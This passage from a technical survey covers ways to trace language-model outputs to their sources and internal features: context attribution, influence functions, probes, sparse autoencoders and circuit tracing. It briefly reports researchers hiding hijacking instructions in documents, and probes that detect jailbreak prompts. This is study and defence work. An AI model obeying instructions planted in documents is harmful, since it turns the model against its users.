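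| Documents present | Actual probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With ten such documents, random deletion removes all of them once in 1,024 runs on average, so a set of 32 runs has about a 3 percent chance of including that case. Otherwise the probability never changes, and ContextCite gives all ten documents a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking it on deletions not used to fit it. But those deletions would almost never remove all ten documents either, so the check probably wouldn't detect the problem. Deleting the ten as a group would reveal the full effect of 0.8, but someone would first have to notice that they contain the same information.

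### Facts the model already knows

A model can still use a fact it learned in training after a document stating that fact is removed. For example, if a programming manual states that a function works in a certain version of a library, and the model already knows this, removing the manual may not change the answer.

Trinh and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning models on some of the facts. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, they built a context from six passages, three from the fine-tuning text and three from text they held back. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top ranks. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 across three models.

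They count this instability as a failure because, they argue, a passage still contributes to the answer after the model has learned its contents. This is debatable, since a method that measures the effect of deleting a passage should give it a lower score if the model no longer needs it. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways.

A second result is a bigger problem for anyone reading these scores. Trinh and colleagues used them to predict whether each passage's information was also in the model's weights, and the best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. On the two smaller models, no other cutoff on the scores helped much. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or repeated something the model knew. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning only stands in for knowledge from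 pretraining, which they could not control.

### Cause, support and citation

A source causes a statement if the model would have been less likely to write it without that source. A source supports a statement if a reader could infer the statement from the source. Often a source does only one of these. If a report says that a company lost 5 million dollars and the model writes that it earned 5 million, the report caused the statement but does not support it. An encyclopedia entry on Paris supports the claim that Paris is the capital of France, but most models would make that claim without the entry.

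Developers train or prompt models to write citations as part of their output, and usually judge a citation by whether the source supports the statement. A citation can pass that test even if the model answered from what it learned in training and then picked a suitable document. Deleting the cited document and running the model again shows whether the answer depended on it, unless another document contains the same information.

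Comparing what caused an output with what supports it can help to find errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to judge its own answers to 2,000 questions. It judged them more accurately when it was given only the sources that ContextCite had scored highest than when it was given the whole context. The researchers also hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response. Such instructions can determine an output without supporting it, and ContextCite ranked them first more than 95 percent of the time.

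Some attribution methods measure association rather than cause. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to recognize which sentences belong together. A second network then picks out the prompt sentences that best match a given output sentence. This needs no access to the model when someone asks for an explanation, but they describe it as observational rather than causal. A sentence can match the output closely without having affected it.

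### Influence functions

Training documents are harder to trace because the model does not store them separately. Each one slightly changes the same billions of parameters. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for every document. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from the finished model:

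change in f if example z is removed ≈ (1 ÷ n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the log probability of an answer, and n is the number of training examples. L(z) is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the example z, and the gradient ∇L(z) measures how that loss changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. ∇f then converts that change into a change in the output.

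For example, a model might have one parameter, set to the average of its training data. If the data are 1, 2 and 6, the parameter is 3. Under a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives a predicted change of −3 ÷ 3 = −1 when the 6 is removed, which would lower the parameter to 2. The correct value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is rough because the 6 is one of only three numbers, and it would be much closer with thousands of numbers.

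The Hessian is the main obstacle to computing influence functions for a language model. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where the Hessian has an inverse, which is generally not true of neural networks. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues made the method practical for large models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian with smaller matrices for each layer. They applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

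### Tests against actual retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the training run. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the final output would respond to a small change in each weight. The calculation works backward from the finished model through every training step. At each step, it records how much the examples in that batch affected the output and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the step before. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up their effects and reverses the sign.

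The researchers tested MAGIC's predictions by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model on the rest, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they removed 1 percent of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK, another established method, did no better than random guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored about 0.25. MAGIC's scores fell as the removed share rose toward 20 percent, because the method assumes that the effects of removing individual examples add up.

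The gap calls for caution about earlier findings from approximate influence functions, but the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training, such as the order of the data, so that they could make predictions about one specific model, whereas the older methods predict an average over many possible training runs. The language tests also covered only fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well MAGIC would do on pretraining, where models acquire most of their facts.

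MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, for every output explained. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point can achieve this, but then the data from those steps gets no score. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation when there are many outputs. A single backward pass can return the influences for a weighted sum of outputs, so the paper's methods compute influences for a few informative sums and use them to approximate the scores for each output. These methods outperformed other computationally feasible ones on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

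*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct test of attribution scores than removing documents at random. The test removes the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring documents, retrains the model from scratch, and checks whether the original output has become less likely. The compute needed for retraining limited this test to four outputs.

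### Matching text and planting facts

An approach that needs less computation is to search the training data for the words in the output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It highlights long passages in an answer that appear word for word in training documents and links to those documents. A match proves that the text was in the training data, but the model might have written the same answer without that document. The search also misses documents that express the same fact in other words.

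Researchers can also plant facts whose origin they know. In *DataDignity* (2026), models train further on fabricated encyclopedia articles and then answer questions about them. An attribution method must find the article behind each answer in a collection that includes decoys, which never count as correct. Planting facts avoids retraining the model each time a document is removed, but it tests only whether a method can find the right source and not whether it can predict what would happen without that source.

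### Facts repeated across thousands of documents

Planted facts are also unusually easy to trace because each appears only in one article and its variants. A common fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, may appear in thousands of documents, which creates the same problem as the two redundant documents in a prompt, but on a much larger scale.

Suppose a model gives a fact a probability of 0.1 before it has seen any documents that state it, and every hundred such documents halve the gap between the probability and 0.9. After 1,000 documents, the probability is about 0.899. Removing one document would lower it by only about 0.000005, and an exact influence function would give this value. Adding up the influences of all 1,000 documents predicts a total drop of about 0.005, whereas removing them all would lower the probability by about 0.8. Influence functions can't show how much the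 model's knowledge depends on the documents as a group, because they measure the slope at a point where the effect has leveled off.

A high LDS would not reveal this error. If the test removes a random 1 percent of the training data, it removes about 10 of the 1,000 documents, far too few for the prediction to fail. Retraining without the 100 highest-scoring documents would still leave 900. Shapley values would capture the total, but they would give each document about 0.0008, and calculating them would require training on a huge number of subsets. Text matching can find many of the documents but can't show whether the output depended on any of them.

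Measuring the effect of the whole group would require finding and removing every document that states or implies the fact, then retraining the model. Even then, the result would describe only the group's combined effect, and the model may not have learned the fact from any particular document.

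## Finding features inside the model

Scores for words and documents do not show what the network computes between the prompt and the answer. This computation is hard to interpret because its intermediate results are unlabeled numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers. To describe the computation in words, researchers start by looking for features, which are properties that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations.

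### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether activations contain information about a chosen property. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, runs the model on them and records the activation x at one layer and position for each text. She then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that this formula matches the labels as closely as possible:

probability of the property = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

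The vector w gives a direction for the property, and accuracy on new texts measures how well that direction works. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of texts without the property from the average of texts with it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to a few neurons (the individual numbers that a layer computes) to see how concentrated the information was. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 datasets for testing probes on properties such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a headline ran on the front page.

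An accurate probe shows that an activation contains some information, but the model may not use it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for sentences in the past tense, the second is 1 for questions, and later layers use only the first. A probe for questions would be right every time, even though the second number never affects the output. Discovering this requires an intervention, such as setting the second number to 0 and checking whether the output changes.

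A probe may also detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize prompts with harmful intent. Their harmful and harmless examples came from different collections and differed in formatting, such as whether the text ended in a bracket, so a probe could have told them apart by formatting alone. The team removed these differences before the main tests. A probe's failure does not show that the property is absent, since the network may store it in a form that no single direction captures.

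### More features than dimensions

Probes find only properties that someone thought to label. Examining neurons one by one would avoid this limit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

For example, three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

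f(1) = (1, 0), f(2) = (−0.5, 0.87), f(3) = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features. A feature's measured strength is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, or zero if that product is negative. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products | Strengths read |
|---|---|---|---|
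| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. When two are active, both appear at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. This interference matters little if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 99 percent of the activations with any active feature have only one. The example also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first number in the activation changes whenever any of the three features is active.

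### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features without specifying them in advance. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths z, one for each entry in a dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the entries' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

z = σ(W · x + b)

x̂ = z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + ... + z(m)d(m) + c

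Training sets the matrix W, the directions d and the constants b and c. In the basic version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, a function known as ReLU. One common size for Gemma-2-2B is 73,728 entries, 32 for every dimension of the activation, with perhaps 160 of them active on a given token. The training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × [ |z(1)| + |z(2)| + ... + |z(m)| ]

The first term measures the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes active entries. A larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

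This penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strengths of the correct entries. If an activation contains one feature at strength 1, and a dictionary entry with the right direction is given strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Several variants therefore control the number of active entries instead of their total strength. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch of activations, so some activations can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and keeps a strength only if it reaches the threshold. Given scores of 5, 2 and 0.5, ReLU keeps all three, TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 5, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 keeps the 5 and the 2.

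Matryoshka autoencoders address a different problem, called absorption. An entry for words that start with L may stop responding to "lion" once a more specific entry covers lions, so the general entry's label becomes subtly wrong. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, and training requires the smaller ones to rebuild the activation without the rest. This encourages the early entries to stay general. Smith and colleagues thought the method had substantially reduced absorption.

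No version of the loss rewards finding the features that the network uses. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the plane always occur together. The correct dictionary needs two active entries, each of strength 1, to rebuild their sum, at a penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds the same activation at a penalty of λ. Training would therefore favor the merged entry, which would score better on both sparsity and reconstruction.

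Anthropic researchers first applied the method to a small one-layer model in 2023 and found entries that responded to text such as Arabic, DNA sequences or legal language. In 2024, teams scaled it up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The best-known entry, in Claude 3 Sonnet, was for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic kept its strength high, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every response. These results showed that the method works on large models and produces at least some entries with recognizable meanings, but they did not show how many entries correspond to features the model uses.

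### Labeling an entry and testing the label

Training gives each entry a direction but no name. The usual way to name an entry is to collect the texts on which it is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of an entry's strongest examples and had it write a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model read the description and predicted which of 100 other texts would activate the entry. The entry's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the 100 texts did activate the entry, so guessing would score 50 percent.

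A bad label can still get a high score. If an entry responds only to baseball but is labeled "sports", nearly every prediction will still be correct, because few random texts are about other sports. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection on harder examples, including texts that use a related word in a different sense. Smith and colleagues note that weak activations often don't seem to match the label, and that averaging over randomly chosen entries can hide a few uninterpretable ones that are active very often.

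A label that predicts when an entry is active is still only a correlation, like a successful probe. To test whether the entry affects the output, one can steer the model by setting the entry's strength z(f) to a chosen value α. The edited activation is the decoder's output with the new strength, plus the error that the autoencoder made on the original activation. Since the decoder is a sum, everything else cancels:

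edited activation = x + (α − z(f)) × d(f)

Adding the error back ensures that only the chosen entry changes. Ablation sets α = 0, which removes the entry's contribution. If the label is "baseball", raising the strength should make the model write more about baseball, and ablation should make it write less about it.

Steering shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that it produced a particular output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried strengths from 100 to 575 and chose the best for each entry. A strength chosen for its effect may be far higher than any the entry reaches on ordinary text. Ablation on the original prompt more directly tests why the model gave its answer, but it can miss a feature that has a backup elsewhere, because removing that feature may not change the output.

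### Trained dictionaries and random ones

Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the right number of entries and the right number of active ones, and then measured explained variance:

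explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of x̂) ÷ (average squared distance of x from its mean)

A true feature counted as recovered if some entry's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), even though their explained variance was about 0.67. In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about 6 percent of activations and others in only one in 300,000. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

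Almost all the features they did recover were among the most common. In the experiment, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without finding the rest. The missing features may be the important ones for an explanation, because an unusual output may well depend on a rare feature.

This test is harsh in that it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas 160 active entries in Gemma-2-2B amount to one for every 14. But TopK did almost perfectly when all features were equally common, so recovery was possible. The data also had no correlations between features. TopK again did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark that includes such correlations. With 20 active entries, the average similarity between true features and their closest entries was 0.64 for TopK and between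 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the team compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random baselines. One kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values and trained the rest. Another kept the encoder's directions fixed at random values and trained only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline trained the decoder's directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. If the standard tests measured whether training had found real features, the fully trained autoencoders should have scored much better than the baselines.

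They didn't. The headline comparison gives the baselines 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The editing test swaps selected strengths between two words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the scores for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B show:

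| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained autoencoders on everything. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared here, since its frozen versions were also competitive.

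The baselines are less random than their names suggest. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines had a trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder can also partly match a feature. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular feature satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a random start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of being within reach of any random start, but this rules out only an exact match. Tightening the constraint to 0.95, which limits the similarity to about 0.3, lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

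The frozen encoder is the more convincing baseline for labels, since random directions determine what activates its entries. About 30 percent of those entries still had interpretability scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match a human concept by chance, so a good label doesn't prove that training found something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They did not test transcoders, related networks that approximate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.

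Noise makes small differences between scores even harder to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests on one autoencoder with five random seeds. For probing with one entry, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Two other tests in the suite remove entries and measure the damage to probes. When they removed 500 entries at a time, scores fell as training went on, so by these measures an untrained autoencoder would be better than a trained one.

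### Performance on practical tasks

Researchers can also evaluate dictionaries by testing whether they help with a task people already care about. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on dictionary entries and compared them with ordinary probes and other standard classifiers. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding dictionary probes to the choices slightly lowered the average test score, even though they were picked for 14 datasets. Dictionary probes also gave no meaningful benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

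Smith and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied harmful intent. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. No single dictionary entry could fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

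These failures affect explanations as well as detectors. The model may still represent harmful intent when no dictionary entry for it is active, either across many entries or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

Steering gave more mixed results. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used sets of 500 concepts and rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any one lowered it sharply. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen later matched entries to concepts using human tags from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and tuned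 the steering strength for each entry separately. This brought the autoencoders close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, but not to prompting. The autoencoders' poor result in AxBench therefore seems partly due to poor labels and settings, and a label written by a language model may misdescribe an entry that does have a clear effect.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. A probe or a prompt is a natural choice for those tasks, but unlike a dictionary, neither can list concepts that nobody has thought of. For example, researchers have used a dictionary to find which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, with candidates such as protest or economic inequality. The same approach could reveal an unexpected property of prompts that biases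 a model's answers. Smith and colleagues used a dictionary this way when they found the formatting differences in their own data.

This defense is reasonable, since someone puzzled by an output usually doesn't know which feature to look for. But it isn't clear that discovery requires a trained dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionary entries to find problems in datasets, then got similar results with simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues did not test their frozen baselines on discovery tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as a dictionary's entries, which challenges the assumption that neurons are unsuitable as units. Some newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words, without using a dictionary.

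### What it takes to believe a feature-based explanation

Suppose someone claims that GPT-2 continued "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" because an entry labeled "Mary" in an autoencoder's dictionary was active. The label should first predict the entry's activity on new texts, including weak activations and near misses, such as sentences where Mary gives the drink. If the claim relies on the dictionary's benchmark scores, the dictionary should also beat frozen baselines on the same tests, over several seeds. Finding a similar entry in a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, would be reassuring.

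The next step is to ablate the entry on the prompt. This should lower the logit for "Mary" relative to "John" by more than ablating other entries with a similar effect on the size of the activation. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested entries of this kind in GPT-2 small. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.73 higher than the other name's. Ablating a name entry reduced this lead by about 0.7, which would lower the odds from about 42:1 to about 21:1. The entries clearly contributed to the answer, but they were not its only cause, since the model still preferred the correct name on 98 percent of prompts when Munigety ablated 15 of them at once.

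The entries that best distinguished one name from another tended to have smaller causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56, so the entry with the most striking examples may not be the cause. The 15 entries together explained only 31 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7 percent for the whole dictionary, so an explanation built from them leaves out most of what the activations contained.

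An explanation meant to cover more than one prompt also needs to be tested on rephrased versions. In Munigety's experiment, the entries mostly stayed active on the right names after rephrasing, but ablating them had much less effect. Checking only whether they were active would have suggested that the explanation still held. The study covers one small model and one narrow task, so the size of these effects may differ in larger models. Ablation also doesn't show how an entry affects the answer. To learn that, researchers have to find the later parts of the network that use the entry.

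## Tracing circuits from input to output

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out one behavior. To find one, researchers must learn which parts affect an output and how those parts affect each other. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or relied on a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin.

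### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Here the clean prompt mentions Dallas and the corrupted prompt mentions Oakland, which is in California. The number to watch is the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". A researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations. She then runs the corrupted prompt but replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored one. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that this closes:

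recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after patching. The recovery is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patched model assigns "Austin" about 2.7 times the probability of "Sacramento", although the prompt still contains "Oakland".

A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the computation happens in that head. If either of two heads is enough to restore "Austin", each scores 1, and if both are needed, each scores 0. The scores also leave out anything the two prompts have in common. The answer to both is a capital, so a head that carries this information would score 0 even though the answer depends on it.

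Patching is also slow. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that each component needs its own forward pass and that testing every combination of *n* components would take 2^n. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with gradients:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope of the logit difference at that activation

One backward pass gives the slopes for all components. As with gradient scores for words, the estimate can be badly wrong when the slope changes along the way.

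Arora and colleagues instead train a ranking of components, so that the output stays the same when the model keeps only the top-ranked components and takes everything else from the other prompt. Their method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores need careful interpretation, because a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. Higher scores come from circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is partly why the team added a second measure.

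Patching shows where information matters but not what the information is. An attention head or a feed-forward block also performs many unrelated functions, so a high patching score for either component is hard to turn into an explanation.

### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic researchers described a more detailed method in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

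The first step is to train transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts its output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs an activation from itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024. They pointed out that an autoencoder's feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the feature very hard to trace through a feed-forward layer. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons with its own features.

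Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = sum over layers k ≤ l of D(k→l) · a(k)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted feed-forward output. Training sets the matrices W and D to minimize the squared prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the advantage of a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that persists through the network tends to get a new feature in every layer. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

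The second step is to build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for the real feed-forward outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, which it predicted with more than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a larger reconstruction error, 21.7 percent compared with 11.5 percent.

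A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. The third step therefore adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the predicted one. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalization scaling factors at their values for this prompt. The resulting "local" replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses, so this match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the entire feed-forward output.

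With attention and normalization frozen, each feature's effect on the input of a later feature is linear, so one can compute an edge between any two features:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight measures how strongly the output of *s*, after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, pushes toward activating *t*. Each feature's contribution to *t* is its activation times its weight, and the contributions from all incoming edges add up to the total input of *t*. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, and an error term contributes −0.5. The input to "say Austin" is then 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the output logits. Error terms have outgoing edges but no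 incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

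For example, suppose "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the input to the "Austin" logit, and "Texas" directly supplies another 0.2 of the input to that logit. The influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. The algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. By default, this removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behavior by about 20 percent.

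A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes" by hand. For example, the "Texas" group includes a feature that responds to text about the state's law and government, because on this prompt it only matters that the feature represents Texas. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, so the final diagram depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

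### Testing the Dallas graph

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains two routes to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other consists of direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features' strengths inside the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

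The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps with places that are not U.S. states needed stronger activation to change the answer.

The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the direct route. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the case as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the original model produces the answer and its output could have contradicted the graph. They add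 that the changed features still belong to the transcoder, so the test is not fully independent of it.

The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the effect on the answer. The intervention holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph.

### What the graphs leave out

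In broader checks on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also removed one feature and measured the effect on another. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable about a single step than about a long chain of steps.

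Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter and cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

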